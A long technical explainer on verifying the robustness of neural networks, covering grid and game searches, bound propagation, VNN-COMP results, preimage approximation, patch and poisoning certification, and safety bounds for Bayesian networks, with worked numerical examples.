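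If the margin at one grid point were only 0.4, its calculated lower bound nearby would be −0.1. The grid would then be too coarse to rule out an adversarial example there, but a spacing below 0.08 would rule one out around that point. In general, the spacing has to be at most 2g/K, where g is the margin at the grid point and K is the margin's constant. Wu and colleagues allow a separate constant for each class, in which case K is the sum of the constants for the two competing classes.

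The argument depends on K being large enough. If the true constant were 15, the margin could fall by 0.75 between points, and the proof with margins of 0.6 would be invalid. A constant that is too large keeps the proof valid but makes the grid finer than necessary. Wu and colleagues say that a tight constant is difficult to estimate, so they fix the spacing and assume that a suitable constant exists, which makes their guarantee conditional on that assumption.

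The larger problem is the number of grid points. For all images within an L∞ distance of 0.1, a spacing of 0.1 requires three points per dimension (down, unchanged and up). At a million network evaluations per second, the cost grows as follows:

| Values allowed to change | Grid points | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | under a millisecond |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 58 minutes |
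| 30 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 years |
| 784 (a whole MNIST image) | about 10³⁷⁴ | never |

L₂ makes this worse, because the centre of a cell gets further from its corners as dimensions are added. In 784 dimensions that distance is 14 times the grid spacing, so with the same margin and an L₂ constant of 10, the spacing could be no more than about 0.004. The argument fails under L₀. Two images that differ slightly in every pixel are at the maximum L₀ distance from each other, so no grid has a point close to every image. Wu and colleagues therefore exclude L₀ from their guarantee and use it only to compare their tool with attacks.

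### Upper and lower bounds

A grid can also give upper and lower bounds on the radius. Suppose the nearest grid point with a different label is 0.3 away and all closer grid points have margins above 0.5. The radius is then at most 0.3. It is also at least 0.25, because any image closer than that is within 0.05 of one of the closer grid points, whose margin rules out a change of label. Wu and colleagues prove this for the general case, where the error is half the size of a grid cell.

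Their theorem requires a sufficient margin at every grid point in the region, which is more than the argument needs. The margin is zero wherever two labels tie, so if the region contains a label change, the grid points next to the boundary almost always fail this test. The lower bound is then the distance to the nearest failing grid point minus half a cell. If that point is 0.2 away and the cells are 0.1 wide, the radius is at least 0.15.

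Checking every grid point is infeasible for whole images, so Wu and colleagues search the grid with a version of the game above. One player picks a feature and the other changes a single value within it by one grid step. If both try to minimise the distance to an adversarial grid point, the value of the game is the distance to the nearest one. Their tool, DeepGame, tightens lower and upper bounds on this value, and the bounds are valid whenever it stops.

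Monte Carlo tree search gives the upper bound, and A*, a shortest-path algorithm, gives the lower bound. A* keeps a list of partly altered images and scores each one by adding the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance still to go. It then expands the image with the lowest score. If the estimate is never too high, no adversarial grid point can be closer than the lowest score on the list.

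The margin provides such an estimate. With a constant of 10, a margin of 0.6 cannot fall to zero within a distance of less than 0.06, so the original image starts with a score of 0.06. An altered image at a distance of 0.1 with a margin of 0.2 has a score of 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12. As A* expands the images with the lowest scores, the lower bound rises. The bounds eventually meet, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of input values.

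In experiments on digits, small photographs and traffic signs, DeepGame's upper bounds were competitive with the best attacks of the time. These bounds reflect how well it finds adversarial examples. The guarantee depends on the lower bound, which requires an exponential amount of computation.

The same game measures which parts of an image are robust. If the player who picks the features tries to prevent a misclassification instead of helping, the value of the game is the distance needed to change the label when changes are steered to the most robust features. In an illustration by Wu and colleagues, an attacker who can choose pixels from anywhere in a picture of a cat needs to change only two to change the label. An attacker confined to the sky or to the cat needs three, one confined to the trees needs four, and one confined to the grass needs five, so an attacker with a budget of four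 pixels fails if restricted to the grass.

### Choosing test points adaptively

A uniform grid wastes test points where the margin is large. In *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) choose each test point using the results so far. Their tool, DeepGO, computes the lowest and highest values that a function of the network's outputs takes over a region. If the lowest margin is above zero, the label stays the same throughout the region.

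Suppose only one pixel can change, from 0 to 0.2, the margin is 0.9 at one end and 0.7 at the other, and K is 10. From each end, the margin can fall no faster than a line with slope 10. The two lines cross at a pixel value of 0.11 and a margin of −0.2, so the label might change. DeepGO therefore tests the network at 0.11. If the margin there is 0.8, new lines from the three tested points cross at a margin of 0.3 on both sides of 0.11. The lowest margin is then between 0.3 and 0.7, so three evaluations are enough to prove that the label holds.

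For several pixels, DeepGO nests this procedure, so each test of one pixel's value requires a complete search over the remaining pixels. If searching over one pixel takes 20 evaluations, three pixels need 8,000 and ten need about 10¹³, so DeepGO could only analyse changes to a few pixels at a time. The number of evaluations does not depend on the size of the network, however, so it could analyse very large networks. This was an advantage in 2018, when competing tools translated the whole network into constraints. Huang and colleagues noted that one of them, Reluplex, had handled networks with 300 ReLUs, while a standard MNIST network had 630,016.

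DeepGO's approach also needs a value for K. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), a later paper that uses the same kind of search, estimates K by multiplying the steepest slope observed so far by a factor greater than 1. The estimate becomes large enough in the limit, but a search that stops early could miss a steeper stretch between two tested points, which would make its lower bound unsound.

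### What replaced these methods

Grid and game methods mostly use only the network's output scores. Bound propagation also uses the weights, which let it carry ranges of values through the layers. This covers changes to all pixels at once, so the computation does not grow exponentially with the number of pixels. Bound propagation belongs to the convex relaxation family, which Kwiatkowska names as the best performer in her 2025 talk, citing VNN-Comp, a competition for verification tools. She lists DLV and DeepGO among the earlier approaches. Searches like that of Wicker and colleagues remain useful for testing a network whose weights are unavailable, since running the network on an adversarial example is enough to confirm it.

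### Pixel distance and meaning

A large radius is reassuring only if images that are close in distance also look alike to people, and the table of distances above shows that this often fails. A proof for an L₂ radius of 2 would cover the single white pixel but not the slight brightening or the one-pixel shift, although nobody would read the digit differently after either. Conversely, changing a few dozen pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, and a network that kept its label under all such changes would be wrong.

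Wicker and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose one distance, since L₀ and L₁ favour a few intense changes and L∞ favours slight changes everywhere. In a 2025 talk, Kwiatkowska wished for "ideally, semantic methods, not pixel-based perturbations". Such methods, based on meaning, would cover changes like fog or a tilted sign.

Some early work tried to move in this direction. Huang and colleagues argued that deeper layers represent an image in a form closer to its content, but their experiments changed individual values by fixed steps. Wicker and colleagues used SIFT to direct their search towards the parts of an image that people notice, but they still counted changed values. Wu and colleagues point out that their theorems hold for any distance that satisfies the standard axioms, and could be adapted to measures of visual similarity. However, the proof would then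 need a Lipschitz constant for the new measure.

Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, extend the maximum safe radius to video. They compute bounds on it with respect to optical flow, which describes how each point appears to move from one frame to the next. A small distance therefore means a small change in motion, however many pixels change. They apply the method to convolutional networks and to recurrent networks, which process frames in sequence. They suggest language as a future application, and Kwiatkowska's group later defined a similar radius for words. The bounds for video cover only changes in motion, so a change in lighting would need a separate proof.

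## Bounding a network's outputs and working back to its inputs

Bound propagation, which has largely replaced the grid and game searches, computes limits on a network's outputs for a whole region of inputs. The same bounds also describe which inputs lead to a given set of outputs, such as all the scores that make a controller fire an engine.

### Linear bounds on one unit

The ReLUs are the only part of a ReLU network that isn't linear. Let z be the value that enters a ReLU, and suppose z stays between l and u for every input in the region. If l is at least 0, the unit passes z on unchanged, and if u is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Either way the unit behaves linearly and needs no approximation. The trouble comes from undecided units, where l is negative and u is positive. Linear relaxation encloses such a unit between two straight lines:

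α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If z ranges from −2 to 2, this line is 0.5z + 1, so at z = 0 it gives 1, while the unit outputs 0. The lower line is sound for every slope in the allowed range, so a program can choose the most useful one.

### Forward and backward propagation

Forward propagation in its simplest form is the layer-by-layer range tracking from the first section. The toy network used there has z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), z₃ = max(0, z₁ + 3z₂) and z₄ = max(0, −z₁ + 2z₂), and the margin between its two scores is 3z₃ + z₄. If both inputs can move by up to 0.1 from (0.5, 0), then z₁ and z₂ each lie between 0.3 and 0.7. So z₃ is at least 1.2, and the value entering z₄ lies between −0.1 and 1.1, which means these ranges don't show whether z₄ is active. Since z₄ is never negative,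 the margin is at least 3.6.

Backward propagation starts from the quantity to be bounded and substitutes one layer at a time until only the inputs remain. The value entering z₄ becomes x₁ − 3x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so z₄ is always active after all. The margin becomes 13x₁ − 9x₂, whose true minimum is 4.3. The forward ranges were looser because z₁ is smallest when x₂ = −0.1 and z₂ is smallest when x₂ = 0.1, and x₂ can't take both values at once.

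When some units are undecided, the substitution uses their lines instead. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line of each unit with a positive coefficient and the upper line of each unit with a negative coefficient. This gives two linear functions of the input that bound the network's output from below and above everywhere in the region.

### Splitting undecided units

If these bounds are too loose to settle a question, the program can split the region at an undecided unit. z is negative on one side and nonnegative on the other, so the unit is exactly linear on each. The program then bounds each side separately and splits again where necessary. This procedure, called branch and bound, turns an incomplete method into a complete one, because the network is linear on any piece with no undecided units. With n undecided units, there can be up to 2ⁿ pieces.

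The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. It adjusts the slopes α by gradient ascent and adds a second set of adjustable numbers, β, to include the condition of each split in the bounds. It runs on graphics processors, which can handle many pieces in parallel.

### What sizes of network verifiers take on

The yearly VNN-COMP gives the best picture of current sizes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list 13 tools and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

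| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying small photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Classifying small photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | Generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying large photographs | 138 million | 150,000 |

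These are the networks in the competition, and a tool that runs out of time on one scores zero, so the largest entries don't show that anyone can verify networks of that size in general. Parameter counts are also a poor measure of difficulty. The image generator with 68 million parameters has only five inputs, and a program can cut a five-dimensional region into small boxes. The transformers are roughly a thousand times smaller but have 3,072 inputs. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and the properties grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022.

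The 2026 organisers also fixed a flaw in how they judged answers. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample must now respect the input limits exactly, and it can overturn another tool's proof only if the output violates the property with no tolerance applied. Rounding still matters close to the boundary, as it did for PRISM.

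### The inputs behind an output

A verifier returns "no" once it finds one adversarial example, whether the network fails on a billionth of the input region or on half of it. The preimage gives more detail because it is the set of all inputs in a region C that the network maps into a set of outputs O. Computing it exactly is rarely feasible, so Kwiatkowska's group approximates it from inside and outside. An under-approximation contains only inputs in the preimage, and an over-approximation contains all of them.

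Consider a network with one unit, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5, on the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1. We want the inputs for which f is at least 0. The true answer is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, a triangle with two sides of length 1.5. Its area is 1.125 out of 4, or 28.1% of the square. The value entering the unit ranges from −2 to 2, so the unit is undecided, and the approximation depends on the line that replaces it:

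| Line used for the ReLU | Resulting condition | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| Lower line, slope 0 | −0.5 ≥ 0, never true | 0% |
| Lower line, slope 0.5 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 12.5% |
| Lower line, slope 1 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5 | 28.1% |
| Upper line | x₁ + x₂ ≥ −1 | 87.5% |

Slope 1 happens to recover the preimage exactly. A verifier computing the minimum of f would instead use slope 0, which gives the correct value of −0.5, while slope 1 gives −2.5. But slope 0 is the worst slope for the preimage, so a preimage method needs its own way to choose the slope.

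The upper line still leaves a wide gap, but splitting the unit into two cases closes it. When x₁ + x₂ is negative, f is −0.5 and no input qualifies. Otherwise, f is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, so the upper and lower bounds both give the true triangle.

### How the preimage algorithm works

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)*, turn this idea into an algorithm for networks with many units. The output set must be a polyhedron, meaning that a list of linear inequalities defines it. "The first action has the highest of four scores", for example, takes three inequalities. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

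1. Compute a linear lower bound for each inequality by backward propagation. The inputs for which all the bounds are non-negative form a polytope, a region with flat sides, and every input in it has the property.
2. Adjust the slopes to enlarge the polytope.
3. Estimate, for each piece of the region, how much of the preimage the polytope misses, and pick the piece with the largest shortfall.
4. Split that piece in two and repeat the first two steps on each half.
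5. Stop when the polytopes cover enough of the preimage or the time runs out.

The second step needs a measure of volume that changes smoothly with the slopes, so that gradient methods can increase it. The program draws random points from the piece and, at each point, applies a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, to a smooth approximation of the lowest bound. It uses the sum of these values in place of a count of the points inside the polytope, because a count jumps when a point crosses the edge.

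There are two ways to split. Input splitting halves the range of one input. The program tries halving each input and keeps the split that gives the largest total volume. This works for a controller with a few inputs, but halving every input of a 784-pixel image once would give 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. ReLU splitting divides the region at an undecided unit, and Zhang and colleagues pick the unit that separates the sampled points most evenly.

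The pieces never overlap, so their volumes can be summed. The result is valid whenever the program stops. With ReLU splitting, the method is also complete for networks like these, given enough time.

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version that also develops the over-approximations. Its new rule for choosing inputs to split reaches the same precision in 49.7% of the earlier computing time on average. It also adds multipliers that enforce the split conditions, as α,β-CROWN does, which raised precision by up to 58.6% on a handwritten-digit task.

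### Coverage and proven proportions

The coverage ratio measures quality as the volume of the under-approximation divided by the volume of the true preimage. In the example above, slope 0.5 gives a ratio of 12.5/28.1, or 44%. For an over-approximation the ratio is above 1, and the upper line gives 3.1. The true volume is unknown for a real network, so the programs estimate it from random points. Sampling errors can make the program stop early or split in the wrong place, but they can't put a bad input into a polytope.

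Quantitative verification asks whether at least a share p of a region has a property. An estimate can't prove this, so Zhang and colleagues compute the polytopes' exact volumes once the estimate reaches p. They proved that a network that assigns cars to four parking lots gives the right answer on at least 95% of the first lot, using two polytopes that together cover 95.2% of it. With six polytopes, they proved that an aircraft collision-avoidance network advises "clear of conflict" on at least 90% of a range of situations in which that advice is correct.

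Both networks have at most four inputs. Exact volumes take a lot of computation in many dimensions, so the percentages for images are estimated from random points. In a comparison on handwritten digits where every pixel could change by 0.04, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while the preimage method needed 3 seconds and two polytopes to cover an estimated 100% of the region. The estimate is useful, but it doesn't rule out an adversarial example in a part of the region too thin for the random points to hit.

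Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, add confidence intervals to the estimates. They redraw the sampled points many times with replacement and measure how much the estimated volumes vary. With 2,000 points, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide on most of their tasks.

They also let users weight some inputs more heavily than others, so users can test fairness for a realistic population. One network predicts whether a person has a high income from five variables that don't include sex. The share of women predicted to have a high income was between 51.1% and 53.2%, and the share of men was between 66.9% and 68.5%. Björklund and colleagues conclude that the network always violates a fairness threshold of 0.15. However, these average figures allow a gap as small as 0.137, so they don't establish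 the violation.

### Results on controllers

Björklund and colleagues' PREMAP2 changes PREMAP in several ways. It usually splits the units whose straight lines lose the most accuracy, rather than those that divide the points evenly. After a split it also tightens earlier layers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a unit receives x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the side where this is at least 0, neither input can be below 0, so the square of possible inputs shrinks to a quarter of its size. PREMAP2 also draws fresh points when a piece has too few left, and skips the slow optimisation for pieces that don't need it. In their tests the new splitting rule and the skipping helped most, while the tightening had little effect because it takes time itself.

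They compared the two tools on five controllers, with ReLU splitting only and a limit of ten minutes. The target was 90% coverage for the first two and 75% for the others:

| Controller | PREMAP coverage | Time | PREMAP2 coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 91.5% | 0.9 s | 100% | 0.2 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90.5% | 3.9 s | 96.4% | 0.8 s |
| Moon landing | 48.8% | 600 s | 75.0% | 30 s |
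| Balancing a pole | 26.6% | 600 s | 77.6% | 21 s |
| Aircraft joining a formation | 0% | 600 s | 46.5% | 596 s |

Restricting the comparison to ReLU splitting exaggerates the progress. These controllers have few inputs, and the 2023 program reached its target by splitting inputs, taking 135 seconds for the Moon landing, 27 for the pole and 35 for the formation flight over the same velocity ranges. On the formation flight, it did better this way than PREMAP2 did with ReLU splitting. Björklund and colleagues acknowledge that input splitting may suit some of these tasks better.

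An engineer can use a controller's preimage to see in which situations the controller will take a given action. Kwiatkowska's group also uses preimages to solve games between players who perceive the world through networks. These figures still cover only one decision at a time.

### Results on patch attacks

In a patch attack, the attacker controls a small area of the image completely, as with a sticker on a road sign. Every pixel in the patch can take any value, so the region is much larger in those directions than in the usual pixel-by-pixel attack. The 2023 results for a digit classifier with six layers of 100 units show how quickly the problem becomes hard:

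| Attack | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels change by up to 0.05 | 100% | 3 s |
| All pixels change by up to 0.08 | 75.1% | 306 s |
| All pixels change by up to 0.09 | 16.5% | 507 s |
| 3×3 patch in the centre | 100% | 3 s |
| 4×4 patch in the centre | 38.2% | 456 s |
| 7×7 patch in a corner | 84.2% | 10 s |

Corner patches are easy, probably because pixels there have little effect on the answer and leave most units decided.

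PREMAP2 extends the method to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter all over an image. They have fewer parameters than fully connected networks but far more units. The one tested here has 28,800 in its first layer alone. The test images were 32×32-pixel traffic signs with patches from 3×3 to 6×6, and the target was 90% coverage within ten minutes. ProbSpec, a competing tool, splits only inputs. "Hard" cases are those that at least one tool couldn't finish without splitting.

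| Share of cases completed | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, all cases | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Convolutional, all cases | 36% | 70% | 13% |
| Fully connected, hard cases | 32% | 79% | 4% |
| Convolutional, hard cases | 30% | 68% | 5% |

A network that keeps its label for 90% of possible patches, counted by volume, is robust to most random stickers, but an attacker will look for one in the other 10%. Björklund and colleagues also moved a patch across a speed-limit sign and ranked the parts of the image by how many patterns there would change the label. The area around the digit 5 stood out. In a test with four images tiled together, the volumes identified the correct image whenever some patch changed the label. In about a fifth of cases no patch did, so the volumes gave no ranking.

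### Why exact preimages are out of reach

A ReLU network is linear as long as each unit stays on or stays off. An exact method has to compute the preimage for each on-off pattern that occurs in the region. The digit classifier has 600 units, so it has up to 2⁶⁰⁰ patterns. Even for collision-avoidance networks with a single layer of 21 units, an exact method took 6,363 seconds on average and needed 131 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues' approximation reached 91% coverage in 11 seconds with 12 polytopes.

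Deciding whether a ReLU network has any bad input in a region is NP-complete, so researchers don't expect to find an algorithm that is fast in every case. Listing the whole preimage is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. Their tool, RF-ProVe, samples inputs, labels each by whether the network's output has the required property, and trains a set of decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input region into boxes, and the tool keeps the boxes in which every sampled input has the property. It then tests each box on n fresh random inputs and discards the box if any of them fails. If all pass, at least a share R of the box has the property, with confidence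 1−δ, provided that n ≥ ln δ / ln R. For 99% of the box at 99% confidence, that takes 459 inputs, however many dimensions the box has.

This avoids the dependence on network size that limits PREMAP, but the guarantee is weaker. Unlike a PREMAP polytope, a box may contain inputs that lack the property. The confidence applies to only one box at a time, and making it hold for 100 boxes together takes 917 inputs per box. One step of the algorithm also looks doubtful. The tool accepts a box without a fresh test if it already contains n training inputs. But the formula assumes that the box was fixed before sampling, and the tree drew the box around those inputs because they all had the property.

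### Graphs, and attacks on the training data

Graph neural networks work on linked items, such as accounts that send each other money. Each item's value depends on a sum, mean or maximum over its neighbours, so an attacker can affect the result by adding or deleting links as well as by changing values. In *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025), Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska present GNNev, a sound and complete verifier that handles up to a fixed number of changes to links and values. It gives a constraint solver a simplified problem, then refines it in steps, reusing the solver's earlier work.

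All the methods so far take the trained network as given, but an attacker may have altered the data that trained it. FullCert (2024), by Tobias Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Mario Fritz, propagates bounds through training. It replaces each training example and each weight with a range of possible values, and the final prediction must hold for all of them.

The ranges tend to grow. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each training step moves it halfway towards a data value x that the attacker can set anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1. The range of values the attacker can give w is never wider than 0.2. Simple interval arithmetic computes w − 0.5(w − x) as if the two occurrences of w were independent, so the calculated width grows from 0.1 after one step to 11.3 after ten. MIBP-Cert, by the same three researchers, instead writes each training step as an optimisation problem that accounts for such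 dependencies. Its bounds are tighter, but solving an optimisation problem at every step is practical only for small models.

Certification also gives attackers a new target. A system that can't certify a prediction has to use a fallback, perhaps a human operator. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz show in *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2023) that an attacker can trigger this fallback by manipulating training examples so that the network becomes uncertifiable whenever a chosen pattern appears in the input. The certifier remains sound, since it approves nothing false, but the system can no longer do its job without the fallback.

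### When robust learning is impossible

Sometimes no training method can produce a robust network from a reasonable amount of data. Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade, Kwiatkowska and James Worrell study this for inputs made of n bits in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). They require the learner to correctly label an altered input, even if its correct label differs from that of the original input.

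If the data can follow any distribution, robust learning fails for every non-trivial class of rules, even when the attacker can flip only one bit. Suppose two rules agree on an input x but disagree on a neighbour of x, and all the training data consists of copies of x. The learner then can't determine which rule is correct. The attacker can flip one bit to reach the neighbour, where any answer the learner gives is wrong for one of the two rules.

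Learning becomes easier if neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities. For rules of the form "these particular bits are all 1", a learner then needs only a polynomial amount of data if the attacker can flip a number of bits proportional to log n. If that number grows faster than log n, no polynomial amount of data is enough.

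## Guarantees for networks with uncertain weights

Training normally produces one set of weights, although many others would fit the training data about as well. These alternatives may disagree on inputs unlike the training data, and a single network's output doesn't show this. A Bayesian neural network assigns a probability to each set of weights. Before using any data, its designer chooses a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each set of weights by the probability of the training labels under those weights, then rescales the products to add up to one. The result is the posterior distribution p(w | D), where w is the full set of weights and D is the training data.

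Each set of weights drawn from the posterior defines an ordinary network, which is either safe on every input in a region or not. Because only some of these networks are safe, the useful quantity is the probability of drawing one that is.

### Probabilistic safety and decision safety

Let T be a region of inputs, S a set of acceptable outputs, and fʷ the network with weights w. There are two properties to keep apart:

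- **Probabilistic safety** is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe on the whole region: P_safe = Prob(fʷ(x) ∈ S for every x in T).
- **Decision safety** holds if the Bayesian network's final answer is acceptable for every x in T. The final answer is the label with the highest average score over the posterior or, when the network predicts a number, the average output.

Neither property implies the other. Suppose there are two labels and the posterior consists of three equally likely networks, each of which gives the correct label a score of 0.4 in its own corner of the region and 0.9 in the other two corners. Every network fails somewhere, so probabilistic safety is 0. But the average score in each corner is 0.73, so the decision there is correct. Now suppose instead that networks with 90% of the posterior probability give the correct label a score of 0.51 everywhere,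 and the rest give it 0. Probabilistic safety is 0.9, but the average score is 0.459, so the decision is wrong.

Probabilistic safety is relevant if someone draws one network and deploys it, while decision safety is relevant if the system averages over many networks, as Bayesian neural networks usually do.

### Certifying boxes of weights

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, compute a lower bound on probabilistic safety as follows:

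1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior.
2. Build a box around it by letting every weight move up and down by a margin, which is larger for weights with a wider distribution.
3. Propagate the input region and the weight box through the network together, which gives a range of outputs.
4. Keep the box if the whole output range is acceptable.
5. Repeat many times, then add up the probability of the boxes kept.

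Every network in a kept box is safe on the whole region, so the sum can't exceed the true probability. Random sampling only affects which boxes the algorithm tries. The bound is therefore certain, unlike an estimate from samples.

Take a network with one weight, y = w·x, where w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3. The input x ranges from 0.9 to 1.1, and an output is safe if it is at least 0.5. The worst input is 0.9, so a network is safe if w is at least 0.5/0.9, or 0.556. The probability of that is about 0.93. The algorithm tries to approach this figure from below:

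| Box for w | Output range | Decision | Probability added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.54 to 1.54 | Keep | 0.818 |
| 1.4 to 2.2 | 1.26 to 2.42 | Keep | 0.091 |
| 0.56 to 0.6 | 0.504 to 0.66 | Keep | 0.020 |
| 0.5 to 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.616 | Reject | 0 |

The first box alone certifies a probability of 0.82, and the three kept boxes together certify 0.929. The rejected box contains a few safe networks, but the algorithm can't count them without dividing the box further. A single box from 0.5 to 1.5 holds 90% of the probability but would have certified nothing, because its lowest output is 0.45.

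Adding the probabilities of overlapping boxes counts the overlap more than once. For example, the boxes from 0.6 to 1.4 and from 0.7 to 1.5 have probabilities of 0.818 and 0.794, which add up to more than 1. Wicker and colleagues' 2020 algorithm merges overlapping boxes. Their later work uses Bonferroni bounds, which here subtract the overlap's probability of 0.750 and give 0.861.

Propagation differs from the ordinary case because both the weight and the value it multiplies vary. Interval propagation checks the four combinations of extremes. If a weight w lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the incoming value x between −1 and 2, the products are −0.6, 1.2, −1.4 and 2.8, so the result lies between −1.4 and 2.8. Linear propagation needs a linear bound on the product. In the example, w − 0.6 and x + 1 are never negative, so neither is their product. Expanding it gives w·x ≥ 0.6x − w + 0.6, which is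 linear in both variables.

Wicker and colleagues tested both versions on a network with 512 hidden units that advises pilots to climb or descend. One property they checked was that the network recommends a descent throughout a given set of situations. Interval propagation certified a probability of 0.974 for this property in 136 seconds, and linear propagation certified 0.980 in 723 seconds. Both used 10,500 sampled boxes.

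They also certified a probability above 0.9 for more than half of 100 handwritten digits, using a network with two layers of 256 units. However, for two-layer networks the pixels could change by only 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, that is about a quarter of one grey level, so no other 8-bit image lies within that range.

### Upper bounds and averaged decisions

An engineer can't tell from a lower bound of 0.82 whether the network is unsafe or the boxes are too loose. In *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) therefore also collect boxes in which every network fails, and subtract their probability from 1 for an upper bound. In the example, every weight up to 0.45 gives outputs below 0.5 for all inputs, so probabilistic safety is at most 0.967. One bad input is enough to make a network unsafe, so an adversarial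 attack can improve this bound. If the attack finds x = 0.9, every weight below 0.556 fails at that input, and the upper bound falls to 0.931.

For decision safety, they use boxes without sorting them into safe and unsafe ones. The lower bound on a label's average score is

Σ P(Jᵢ) · (lowest score for any input in T and any weights in Jᵢ) + (lowest possible score) · (probability outside the boxes)

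If the boxes hold 90% of the probability and the lowest score in each is 0.8, the average score is at least 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.72. This is above 0.5, so no other label can have a higher average. The formula uses 0 for weights outside the boxes because softmax scores can't be negative. When the network predicts an unbounded number, those weights could lower the average without limit, so the formula gives a useful bound only if something else restricts the output.

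The largest experiment covers 40 small networks that advise pilots to turn left or right. Wicker and colleagues divided the whole input space into 1.8 million cells and computed both bounds for each:

| Verdict | Condition | Share of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | At least 98% of the probability gives the correct advice throughout the cell | 74% |
| Unsafe | Less than 5% does | about 20% |
| Undecided | Neither bound settles it | about 6% |

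The system is 92% accurate, and from this Wicker and colleagues conclude that roughly 18% of its decisions are correct but not robust. Some of that 18% may come from undecided cells, so it is better to treat the figure as an upper limit. The networks did worst on strong turns, where the researchers certified only 53% to 55% of cells as safe. They suspect that the training data had too few such turns.

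The same bounds can certify that a network keeps every label's score low on inputs that belong to none of its classes. For a digit classifier shown photographs of clothing, they certified on average that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel could raise any label's score above 0.4. They gave no guarantee for changes of up to 0.10.

Colour images were harder. On photographs of two kinds of traffic sign, the researchers certified 53.8% of 250 images as correct for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. The network had 471,000 parameters and an accuracy of only 72%, because they had trained it for robustness. Without robust training the accuracy was 98%, but they could certify none of the images. They acknowledge that 72% is too low for deployment.

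### Why boxes struggle with many weights

The probability of a box is the product of one factor per weight when the weights are independent. These factors are all below 1, so the product shrinks quickly as the network grows. The table gives the best case, a box centred on the mean of a normal distribution:

| Number of weights | Probability within 2.5 standard deviations | Margin needed to hold 90% |
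|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 1.6 standard deviations |
| 100 | 29% | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁵⁴ | 4.4 |
| 101,770 | 10⁻⁵⁵² | 4.9 |

The last row matches the size of a digit classifier with 128 hidden units. Wider boxes hold more probability, but they also widen the range that enters every unit, and the output range soon becomes too wide to prove anything. Taking more samples doesn't fully solve this. Wicker and colleagues say the number of samples has to grow with the square of the number of hidden units to keep the same accuracy. Even with unlimited samples, the bounds need not converge to the true value, because propagation also adds error.

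This arithmetic is hard to reconcile with some of their published settings. For that digit classifier, they report five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. By their formula, five such boxes contain almost no probability, so the lower bound on every label's average score should be close to zero. But the average lower bound they report stays above 0.5 for pixel changes of up to 0.075. The settings for the turn advice and the traffic signs raise the same problem. The boxes may have been wider than stated, or the program may have computed their probability differently. These figures need an independent check before anyone relies on them.

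### Sampling networks instead

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, use sampling instead of boxes to estimate the probability that an adversarial example exists. They repeatedly draw a network from the posterior and check it with a verifier for ordinary networks. The share of networks that fail is the estimate.

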